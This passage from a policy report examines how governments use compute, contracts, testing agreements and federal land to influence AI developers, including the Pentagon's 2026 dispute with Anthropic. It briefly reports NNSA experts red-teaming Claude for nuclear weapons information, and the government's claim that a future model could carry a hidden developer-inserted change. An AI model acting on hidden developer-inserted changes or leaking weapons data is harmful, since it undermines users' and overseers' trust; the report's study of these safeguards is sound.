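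The Emirati company G42 is the clearest example of a change in conduct. It had worked closely with Chinese technology companies, but in 2023 it began replacing their equipment to keep its access to American chips and partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the following year. The Emirati government had money, land and energy, but it needed chips that the US government could withhold.

Gulf money may also have changed a frontier developer's behavior. In 2024, Anthropic cited national security in ruling out Saudi investors as buyers of a large block of its shares. In July 2025, *WIRED* published a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff the company would seek Gulf investment because staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He wanted investors to have no control over the company but acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give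 them some influence. No public compute program the size of Britain's or India's has ever put Anthropic in that position.

### Why scarcity is not enough

Motif and Sarvam had few alternatives, and the support they received was large compared with their own funds. Both conditions seem to affect how much influence a government gains. Chinese developers have few good alternatives to Nvidia's chips, but a city voucher is worth too little to make a large company change its plans. Stargate UAE would be large even for OpenAI, but OpenAI can also expand in the United States and elsewhere, which limits what the Emirati government can ask for.

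Governments have mostly asked for things that developers also wanted. Korean and Indian officials wanted capable domestic models, and so did the companies that applied. Only a few of the conditions, such as LG's open license or the inspection of training logs, would have burdened a company already planning such a model. None of these programs is known to have made a developer delay a release because a model was dangerous, so they provide little evidence about conditions of that kind.

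South Korea's planned frontier project could provide better evidence. If the government becomes a shareholder in a company that depends on the government's 10,000 chips, it could require outside safety tests before every release. The company would find it hard to refuse unless it could raise the money elsewhere. However, Ryu's stated goal is to approach the best Chinese open models, so even if the company accepted the requirement, it would apply to a developer behind the American frontier. The government would also face pressure not to slow down its national champion.

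## What has each side gained from US national laboratory partnerships with AI companies?

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, which run several of the world's fastest supercomputers. The laboratories have worked closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies since 2024, but the companies have mostly given the government compute and models rather than receiving compute from it. In return, they have received expert feedback, help with nuclear weapons risks that they could not legally get elsewhere, and political goodwill. Federal officials have also obtained access to unreleased models without offering compute in exchange.

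### Anthropic's nuclear tests

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA's experts tried to make the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model reveal information that could help someone build a weapon, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top-secret environment that Anthropic provided through its partnership with Amazon's cloud division. The pilot later expanded to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

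The work led to a safeguard that Anthropic announced in August 2025, a classifier that automatically separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. FedScoop reported that NNSA supplied a list of warning signs and checked how the classifier labeled more than 300 artificial prompts. The classifier was 96 percent accurate in these early tests. Anthropic now uses it on real conversations with Claude and planned to share the method with other frontier developers.

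Anthropic could hardly have built this alone. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, so a company can't simply hire former weapons designers to write a test. Anthropic said in a statement quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) that this secrecy makes the risks hard for a private company to evaluate by itself.

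### OpenAI's model on Venado

On January 30, 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, would share it. Nothing in the published terms lets OpenAI use the machine for its own work.

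OpenAI had little need for Venado's compute. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), each about as fast as an H100 for AI. Together, they equal roughly 0.15 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of the year.

OpenAI set the only published condition on how the laboratories use the model. It said its support for nuclear security work would involve "careful and selective review of use cases" by its own researchers with security clearances.

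A Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* describes how an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. By late August the model was running on a classified network, where scientists could use it to study how plutonium ages, among other things. Demand was overwhelming, and Gary Grider, a supercomputing manager at Los Alamos, said, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

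This dependence gives OpenAI some bargaining power. The laboratory controls the computer, but o3 becomes less useful as newer models overtake it, and only OpenAI can supply its successors.

### The Genesis Mission

The partnerships grew into a national program in November 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data. In December, the department signed collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

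Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* noted that the order named no budget. GovConWire lists over $320 million in December for AI models, robotics and automated laboratories, $293 million in March for research teams, and a $1 billion partnership with Japan in June. The federal commitments of more than $5 billion followed in July, spread over more than 15 agencies. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting money to it from other research.

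Companies contribute through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which began in February 2026. By July it included all 17 laboratories, five NNSA sites and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The members had promised more than $800 million in compute, models, expertise and cash.

The first 278 Genesis Mission research awards went mostly to the kinds of users that other public compute serves. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The winners get time on the laboratories' supercomputers and access to AI models from the department's industry partners.

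### Donated compute

In October 2026, the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the consortium. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists the three largest amounts, and *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026) adds those for Anthropic and Google.

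| Company | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | Five years |
| AMD | $500 million | – |
| OpenAI | $200 million | – |
| Anthropic | $150 million | Three years |
| Google | $150 million | – |
| Six others | About $400 million | – |

The total is twice what the administration requested for seven new AI supercomputers in 2027. But some of it may never reach a laboratory, because Nvidia's billion is also meant for university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government, and the company hasn't said how it will divide the money (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*). The companies also haven't explained how they will set compute aside for scientists, whose credits are for time on machines that the companies also sell to paying customers.

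These sums are small for the developers. OpenAI's whole pledge is worth 0.4 percent of its compute bill for 2026. Anthropic's comes to $50 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of what it was spending on compute in the first half of 2026. The pledges probably cost the companies even less, because they value credits at the prices they charge.

OpenAI had made a smaller offer in July, itemized in its *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026). It included $4 million of access to its coding tool for about 2,000 researchers, $3 million for two large scientific projects, and up to $10 million of model use for $2.5 million. That discount is generous, but a team that builds its work around OpenAI's models would pay four times as much once the discount ended. Microsoft pledged $60 million in July. Burt reports that $40 million is cloud and AI credits over three years, and the rest is engineering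 and other support.

#### Setting conditions on a gift

Like NSF with its donated cloud credits, the department can't threaten to withhold compute that the companies are giving it. It can only refuse the gift, and the donor would lose only the benefits it expected in return. Suppose OpenAI's $200 million of credits cost it $100 million to provide and bring it $150 million worth of goodwill and useful feedback. OpenAI would then accept conditions that cost it up to $50 million. If the government asked for more, OpenAI would do better to sell the compute to someone else. In the earlier example, delaying a new model by one month could cost a frontier developer $560 million in revenue, so no donor would agree to such a delay in order to make a gift this size.

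The government would also find it awkward to turn the companies away, because that would disrupt its own program. It has promised its researchers access to the companies' models, and it required large teams applying for the $293 million in grants to have a company partner.

The department has several donors, though, and could do without any one of them. If Google alone objected to a condition, the department could use models from OpenAI and Anthropic instead. This would work for a condition that some developers don't mind, such as letting NNSA test each new model for nuclear risks. It would work much less well for a condition that all of them dislike, because they could all reduce their gifts.

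### Shared machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge

The department has traditionally bought its supercomputers and decided who may use them. But in October 2025 it announced several machines for which companies pay much of the cost and get some of the computing time.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main partners | Chips | Announced schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, Oracle, HPE | AMD MI355X | Early 2026 |
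| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | First half of 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | None given |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | AMD MI430X | Delivery in 2028 |

Solstice, by far the largest for AI, was still in planning in October 2026.

A department official told Reuters that under the deal with AMD, the department would host the machines, the companies would provide the equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer* likewise reports that Solstice will involve "industry investments and use cases." The announcements leave out who will own each machine and how the partners will divide the computing time.

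The companies will probably pay for most of Solstice. At $30,000–40,000 each, its Blackwell chips alone would cost $3–4 billion, while the administration asked for only $1.2 billion for seven machines in 2027. If the companies pay more, they can reasonably expect more hours on the machine, which leaves the government fewer to offer anyone else.

Suppose the government and Oracle split Solstice equally. At the April 2026 rental price of $3.68 an hour per chip, the government's 50,000 chips would be worth about $1.6 billion a year. That is a serious offer even to a frontier developer. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, it would make up for delaying a new model by nearly three months. But to offer that much, the government would have to give one company all of its time on a machine it wanted for scientists. Oracle could rent out the other half commercially, perhaps to the same developer,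 with no safety conditions.

The government could avoid this by writing its conditions into the hosting agreement, so that they applied to everyone who used the machine. That would make the machine harder for Oracle to rent out, and Oracle would want something in return, such as a larger share of the hours. In that negotiation, the government would rely mainly on its site and power supply, which it can also offer to companies that build their own data centers on the department's land.

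Other new machines will have no computing time available for companies. For example, Mission, which NVIDIA expects to be operating at Los Alamos in late 2027, is for classified work.

### What companies cannot buy

Chips are the most replaceable resource the laboratories have. Scientists' time is harder to get, although a company can buy some of it. On February 28, 2025, scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying out frontier models on problems from their own fields. OpenAI put their number at 1,500 in one document and at more than 1,000 in its later announcement. Anthropic, which also took part, said that real research problems would give a more authentic picture of what its model could do. At $200 an hour, a day with 1,000 specialists would cost about $1.6 million. A company could easily afford that but would struggle to assemble so many people with the right expertise at once.

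Los Alamos says that the national laboratories' research facilities generate scientific data that is unavailable anywhere else. A developer that wants its models to be good at fusion or materials science would value this data, and the laboratories could share some of it under conditions. But much of what government scientists produce is already public, and conditions can't apply to data that anyone can download.

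Classified weapons data is the scarcest of all, and commercial models do poorly on weapons questions because they lack it. But the government can't reward AI companies with this data, because it can't let the data into a commercial product. Even the three weapons laboratories don't pool their data. Sandia Lab News describes a prototype model that they train jointly by exchanging only the model's parameters, so each laboratory's data stays where it is.

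The government can share the judgment of people who know nuclear secrets. NNSA's experts could tell Anthropic which answers were dangerous without fully explaining why. Anthropic wanted this help, had no other legal source for it, and changed how it monitors Claude as a result. No offer of public compute has had such a clear effect on a frontier developer's product.

Even so, expertise is an odd kind of leverage. Anthropic already had the same questions about nuclear risk and welcomed the answers, so NNSA did not have to push it into anything burdensome. NNSA also could not credibly threaten to withdraw its help, because a chatbot that gave away weapons information would be a problem for the government too. Expertise can persuade a willing developer to add a safeguard, but it has little influence over an unwilling one. It also covers only certain dangers, mainly nuclear weapons and some biological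 and cyber threats.

### Testing without an offer of compute

Most of the government's testing of frontier models happens under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024 with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They agreed to give the center access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026, the institute announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but it later removed the announcement without explanation, CIO Dive reports.

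These tests have changed at least one product. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The fix took little effort and was in OpenAI's interest, so it is weaker evidence of what a developer would do if testers found a problem that took months to solve.

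The government went further on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had alarmed officials because it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The order told agencies to design classified tests to identify the most powerful models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The government can then ask the developer for up to 30 days of access before release, and ask it to give early access to some operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities.

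Developers may refuse to take part. The order forbids officials to turn the process into a license or any other prior approval, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, but technology executives and some of the president's advisers thought that was too long, and Trump postponed signing it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called the final version an important step forward.

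The change from 90 days to 30 gives a rough idea of what companies will do without getting anything in return. A developer can probably fit a month of government testing around its own final checks with little disruption, but three months would be more likely to delay the release.

Companies cooperate because testing helps them find faults, may make stricter laws less likely, and pleases an important customer. Anthropic is also paying for more testing. In September 2026, it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships*.

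### What conditional compute would add

Developers are already being asked to give the 30 days for free, so an offer of compute would add little there, but it might persuade them to give the other 60. If those 60 days delayed a release by two months, a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would lose about $1.1 billion, by the same calculation as before. At $3 per GPU-hour, the government would have to provide about 43,000 H100s for a year to make up for that loss, and do so again for each major release. That is nearly equivalent to El Capitan, its largest machine for weapons research. The government would need to provide much less compute if most of the testing overlapped with the developer's own.

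Compute could also make the agreements more dependable. A developer can stop cooperating with CAISI whenever it likes, but one using a government machine under contract would lose access to the machine if it stopped. However, a one-month delay would now cost Anthropic more than the 10,000 chips in the earlier example are worth, so the threat of losing them would be a weak deterrent.

Public machines may be more useful to the testers themselves. A government that runs a developer's model on its own secure computer can ask classified questions without the developer seeing them, and doesn't depend on the developer's servers to finish its tests. Venado shows that this is technically possible with a few thousand chips, far fewer than it would take to interest OpenAI. But developers would have to trust the government to protect their weights. OpenAI had already released o3 when it took the weights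 to Los Alamos, and an unreleased model would be a more attractive target for thieves. Some developers may prefer a secure commercial cloud, like the one Anthropic used for its nuclear tests.

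## Does government have more influence as a buyer of AI than as a provider of compute?

In February 2026, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, but the government threatened to cut the company off from business worth billions. No public compute program could have threatened a loss that large, yet Anthropic still refused. The dispute also shows that a large buyer can use its power to push for weaker safeguards as well as stronger ones.

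### How a buyer's power differs from a provider's

A developer that loses free public compute worth $100 million a year has to spend about $100 million a year to rent the same hours elsewhere. A government that stops buying $100 million of AI services a year does less damage, because the developer no longer has the cost of serving that customer. If that cost was half of the revenue, the developer loses $50 million. The loss may be smaller during a shortage. Anthropic was rationing its customers' use of Claude in the spring of 2026, so it could have sold other customers any capacity that the government gave up.

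Dollar for dollar, a subsidy gives a government more leverage than a purchase, but a buyer has other advantages. A purchase contract can set terms for the product itself, including how the product may be used, whereas a compute provider mostly controls what happens on its own machine. Other customers may also trust a model more once it has passed the military's security checks. Most importantly, the government buys from thousands of companies that use AI themselves. If it makes those companies stop dealing with a developer, the developer loses their business too.

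### What the government buys

In mid-2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It can spend up to $200 million under each agreement, but may spend much less. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, arranged deals for civilian agencies at nominal prices in August and September 2025.

| Developer | Civilian price per agency | The Pentagon's $200 million ceiling is equal to |
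|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1 for a year | About a day of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | $1 for a year | About three days of its revenue in March 2026 |
| Google | 47 cents, through 2026 | Less than five hours of its parent company's revenue in 2025 |
| xAI | 42 cents for 18 months | About five days of the rent Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay xAI's owner, SpaceX |

These sums give the government little of the influence it had in the early 1960s, when it bought almost every microchip. A developer that charges an agency $1 loses no money if the agency cancels. The civilian deals are more like the compute credits that companies donate to the national laboratories. The deals bring in users and goodwill, but the government's influence depends on developers hoping that agencies will pay full price later, as they presumably do.

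### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser rules than it gave the public, which let them use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the company always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

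Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

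In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the language. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency.

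Hegseth also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders for chips ahead of other customers'. He would have declared Anthropic essential to national security and made it supply Claude without the restrictions. As Judge Lin later pointed out, this would have been hard to defend alongside a claim that the company was a danger to national security. It might also have failed, because Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of the usual terms of sale that a buyer with a priority order has to accept.

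Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### The blacklisting

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, the ban covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the military and rent Anthropic most of its compute. The Pentagon was therefore threatening Anthropic's supply of chips, even though it owned none of them.

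Agencies acted within hours or days. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury stopped using Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, whose experts had helped Anthropic build its nuclear safeguard, sent the company stop-work orders.

In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. That brought the government's measures to four, and the courts have treated them differently.

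| Measure | Who had to stop doing what | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | All federal agencies had to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin ruled in August that agencies acted unlawfully in carrying it out |
| Hegseth's announcement | Military contractors had to stop all business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful in August |
| Designation under a 2010 law (section 3252) | Anthropic could not supply national security systems, even as a subcontractor | Lin ruled it unlawful in August |
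| Designation under a 2018 law (section 4713) | The Pentagon and its contractors had to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems | The D.C. Circuit upheld it in September |

On March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memo that justified the designation. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

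### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined on April 8 to suspend the other designation. It wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions," including what counts as a supply-chain risk, but it thought financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the two rulings left Anthropic unable to sign new defense contracts but free to keep working with other agencies.

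In her final ruling on August 27, Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond before acting. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk under the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

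On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

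### The government's case

The government's main argument is that Congress and elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools, and a supplier should not add its own limits. Michael testified that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation when speaking to another contractor. An officer planning an operation might reasonably worry about depending on such a supplier. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for the military.

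The government also argued that AI models are too opaque for it to trust one from a supplier it distrusts. It said a future version of Claude might contain a hidden change that reflected Anthropic's views. Two of the three appeals judges seemed persuaded. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

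### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that it can't see, change or switch off Claude once the model is running on a military system, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. The government didn't dispute this evidence. In his memo and in a statement to the court, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but government lawyers later dropped that claim and argued instead that future versions posed a risk. Judge Lin noted that many other technology suppliers could also slip an unwanted change into an update, so only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart.

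Before the blacklisting, Amodei also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation Michael mentioned. Anthropic's lawyer said in May that if the Pentagon did not trust the company, it could simply have stopped buying from it.

The government's own conduct makes its fear of sabotage hard to believe. Besides Michael's email of March 4, White House officials met Amodei in April to discuss working together on Claude Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. But even without a risk of sabotage, a military could reasonably object to a supplier's veto and refuse to buy a product with limits it dislikes. It is harder to say whether the military may also punish the supplier for insisting on those limits.

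Anthropic argued in its rehearing petition that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If the ruling stands, the next developer to receive such a threat will have more reason to take it seriously.

### Why the threat failed

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract and almost eight times the value of the 10,000 chips in the earlier bargaining example. Anthropic had good reason to make the harm sound large in a lawsuit, but the government offered no competing estimate. Over a hundred business customers contacted the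 company, worried about the measures, and one partner with a contract worth millions a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Most of this loss never happened. Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the spring and the third quarter, even though the company could not sign new defense contracts for most of that time, so losing the Pentagon as a customer did not noticeably slow its growth. Nobody knows how much damage a full boycott by military contractors would have done.

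A developer will take a government's threat less seriously if it expects to win in court. If a ban would cost it $3 billion but it sees only a one-in-three chance that judges will let the ban stand, its expected loss is $1 billion. A government has less legal trouble when it declines to renew a contract or a grant of compute, but the developer then stands to lose much less.

Anthropic's decision was also only partly about money. The company said removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." A developer that gives up such a principle may lose the staff and customers who chose it for that principle. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that many people in the industry cared about the outcome.

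The Pentagon had alternatives too. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected similar principles on surveillance and the use of force. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater." Whoever was right, the Pentagon could replace Claude for many purposes, so Anthropic lost a customer by refusing but did not keep the military from getting AI.

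The threat also affected companies outside the dispute. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had frozen partnerships and did not know which rules applied to products made with Claude's help. The Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious contractor may go further than the law requires, which extends the government's influence in ways a court can't easily undo.

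### Could a buyer demand more safety?

Military buyers already impose some demanding safety and security conditions. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, and Claude had to meet the strictest federal standards for cloud services that handle unclassified data. Each new version is also tested before the military uses it, which is close to what advocates of safety testing want, and Anthropic accepted this as part of doing business.

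However, these tests only affect what the military uses. Anthropic can release a model to the public whether or not the Pentagon has approved it. To influence public releases, the government would have to make its purchases depend on how a developer treats all its models, and by the earlier arithmetic it could ask for little. If a contract brought in $50 million of profit a year, a developer would have reason to accept conditions costing up to that amount. A one-month delay could cost Anthropic $560 million in revenue, more than ten times as much.

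In theory, threatening to withdraw $2 billion of business could make a developer accept a delay of more than three months. A future administration might try to make such a threat under the supply-chain laws by treating an inadequately tested model as a security risk. It would have a better argument than the Pentagon had against Anthropic if testers had found a real flaw. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling concerns what the Pentagon allows into its own systems, and even under it, the government could not necessarily stop a developer from selling the same model to everyone else.

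A buyer's own interests can also limit which safeguards it seeks. The Pentagon wants secure, reliable models, so it has good reason to test for those qualities. It has less reason to want limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, because those limits protect other people from the Pentagon itself. An agency that only tested models would not face this conflict, but it would also lack the Pentagon's budget.

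### The GSA clause

In March 2026, days after the designation, GSA proposed similar terms for civilian contracts. Its draft clause covered AI sold through the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies across the government buy from. The clause gave the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's own policies.

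Suppliers also had to offer only American AI systems, report security incidents within 72 hours, and keep government data out of model training. They had to say whether they had modified a model to comply with rules other than those of the US federal government, such as European regulations.

The draft applied to any company that sold AI through the catalog, and it made each seller responsible for the developer whose model it used. A developer could be pressured to accept the terms even if it sold to the government only through a cloud company or a reseller. Industry groups objected that a small reseller could not force such terms on a large developer, and that it was unclear which products counted as American, since much software contains open-source parts from around the world. GSA gave them two more weeks to comment, until April 3.

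A clause of this kind could just as easily require that outside experts test a model before its release. The requirement would apply to every developer that sells models to agencies, so complying would not put any of them at a disadvantage to another government supplier. But a developer could offer agencies a separate version, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, unless the clause covered all of its models. A developer that charges agencies $1 a year could also leave the catalog without losing much revenue.

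## Can land, power and permits influence data-center builders more than compute can?

In March 2026, the US Department of Energy announced plans for a 10 GW data center campus at a former uranium plant in Ohio. Five months later, OpenAI took a 20-year lease on most of it. No public compute program has offered a frontier developer anything close to that size. The company building the campus promised billions of dollars for power lines and other benefits, but no published term covers the safety of the models OpenAI will run there. In January 2025, President Biden had ordered agencies to put such terms into leases of federal land, but President Trump revoked the order six months later.

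### Why power can be harder to get than chips

A developer can ship chips to any country that allows them, but only some places have a large supply of electricity. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might end up with chips it could not plug in.

Builders can put up a data center fairly quickly. *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that the Department of Energy expected them to need six to 18 months to prepare and one to two years to build. Getting electricity to the site often takes longer. The figures below come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the Virginia utility Dominion, the International Energy Agency, the Texas grid operator and the British energy regulator.

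| Bottleneck | Wait or size | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US power plant, from connection request to operation | About five years (median) | Plants finished in 2023 |
| Connection for a large data center in Northern Virginia | Up to seven years | 2024 |
| New transmission line in a rich country | Four to eight years | 2025 |
| Connection requests from large users in Texas | 226 GW, over 2.5 times the state's record demand | November 2025 |
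| Connection requests from new users in Britain | 125 GW, up from 41 GW seven months earlier | June 2025 |

The last two figures exaggerate real demand, because companies often request connections in several places and build in only one. But speculative requests still lengthen the queue for everyone else.

Local opposition can stop a data-center project even when it has secured electricity. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that two Tennessee counties were introducing two-year bans on new data centers in 2026. The Trump administration is offering federal land partly to get around such opposition, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026).

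The land is worth little. Perkins Coie puts the area available at the department's site in Paducah, Kentucky, at about 785 acres. Even at $100,000 an acre, a generous price for rural Kentucky, it would cost less than 0.1 percent of the $100 billion that investors plan to spend there. A site's value comes from the time it saves. Anthropic paid SpaceX about $4.5 billion a year above the market rate for chips it could use immediately, which gives a rough idea of how much that time can be worth. If a federal site let a developer in the same position open as much capacity a year sooner than any alternative, the developer might accept conditions that cost it up to about $4.5 billion. The government would have almost no leverage if another site were just as quick.

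### The terms in Biden's order

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites they could lease for "frontier AI data centers," defined as those able to produce a model that roughly matched or surpassed the best of its time. Agencies were to choose the winning bidders by the end of June 2025, and the data centers were to be running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

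The government would not subsidize the projects. Builders had to pay the market price for the land, along with the cost of environmental reviews, power lines and eventual demolition. In return, agencies would speed up permits and help find unused grid capacity. The order listed ten kinds of lease terms, including these:

| Subject | What the lease was to require |
|---|---|
| Security | Follow federal standards for protecting buildings, equipment and data, including model weights |
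| Model evaluation | Sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute to help it study and test models for serious risks |
| Government access | Take part in regular national security assessments and offer the government models on at least market terms |
| Investors | Disclose sources of money and exclude any that the government considers a security risk |
| Clean power | Obtain enough new low-carbon electricity to match the data center's use hour by hour |
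| Chips | Buy an appropriate share of advanced chips made in the United States, or plan to make this possible |
| Small companies | Plan to offer startups any computing capacity not set aside for frontier training or other uses |

The evaluation term covered every model developed, modified, stored or run at the site, including models trained elsewhere and brought there to serve customers. A developer could still exempt its best model by keeping it away from the site entirely, much as it could keep its most important work off a public supercomputer.

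The term also required builders only to help with evaluations. The order didn't require a model to pass a test or authorize officials to delay its release. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had voluntary testing agreements with the institute, the lease would mainly have made those promises contractual. It would have added more obligations for a developer without such an agreement, such as xAI.

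The most expensive term was probably the one on clean power. A builder could use gas only if it captured at least 90 percent of the carbon dioxide, and it had to match the data center's electricity use with clean power in every hour, including on windless nights. The order required agencies to impose its terms only as far as the law and their view of the public interest allowed.

### The order that replaced it

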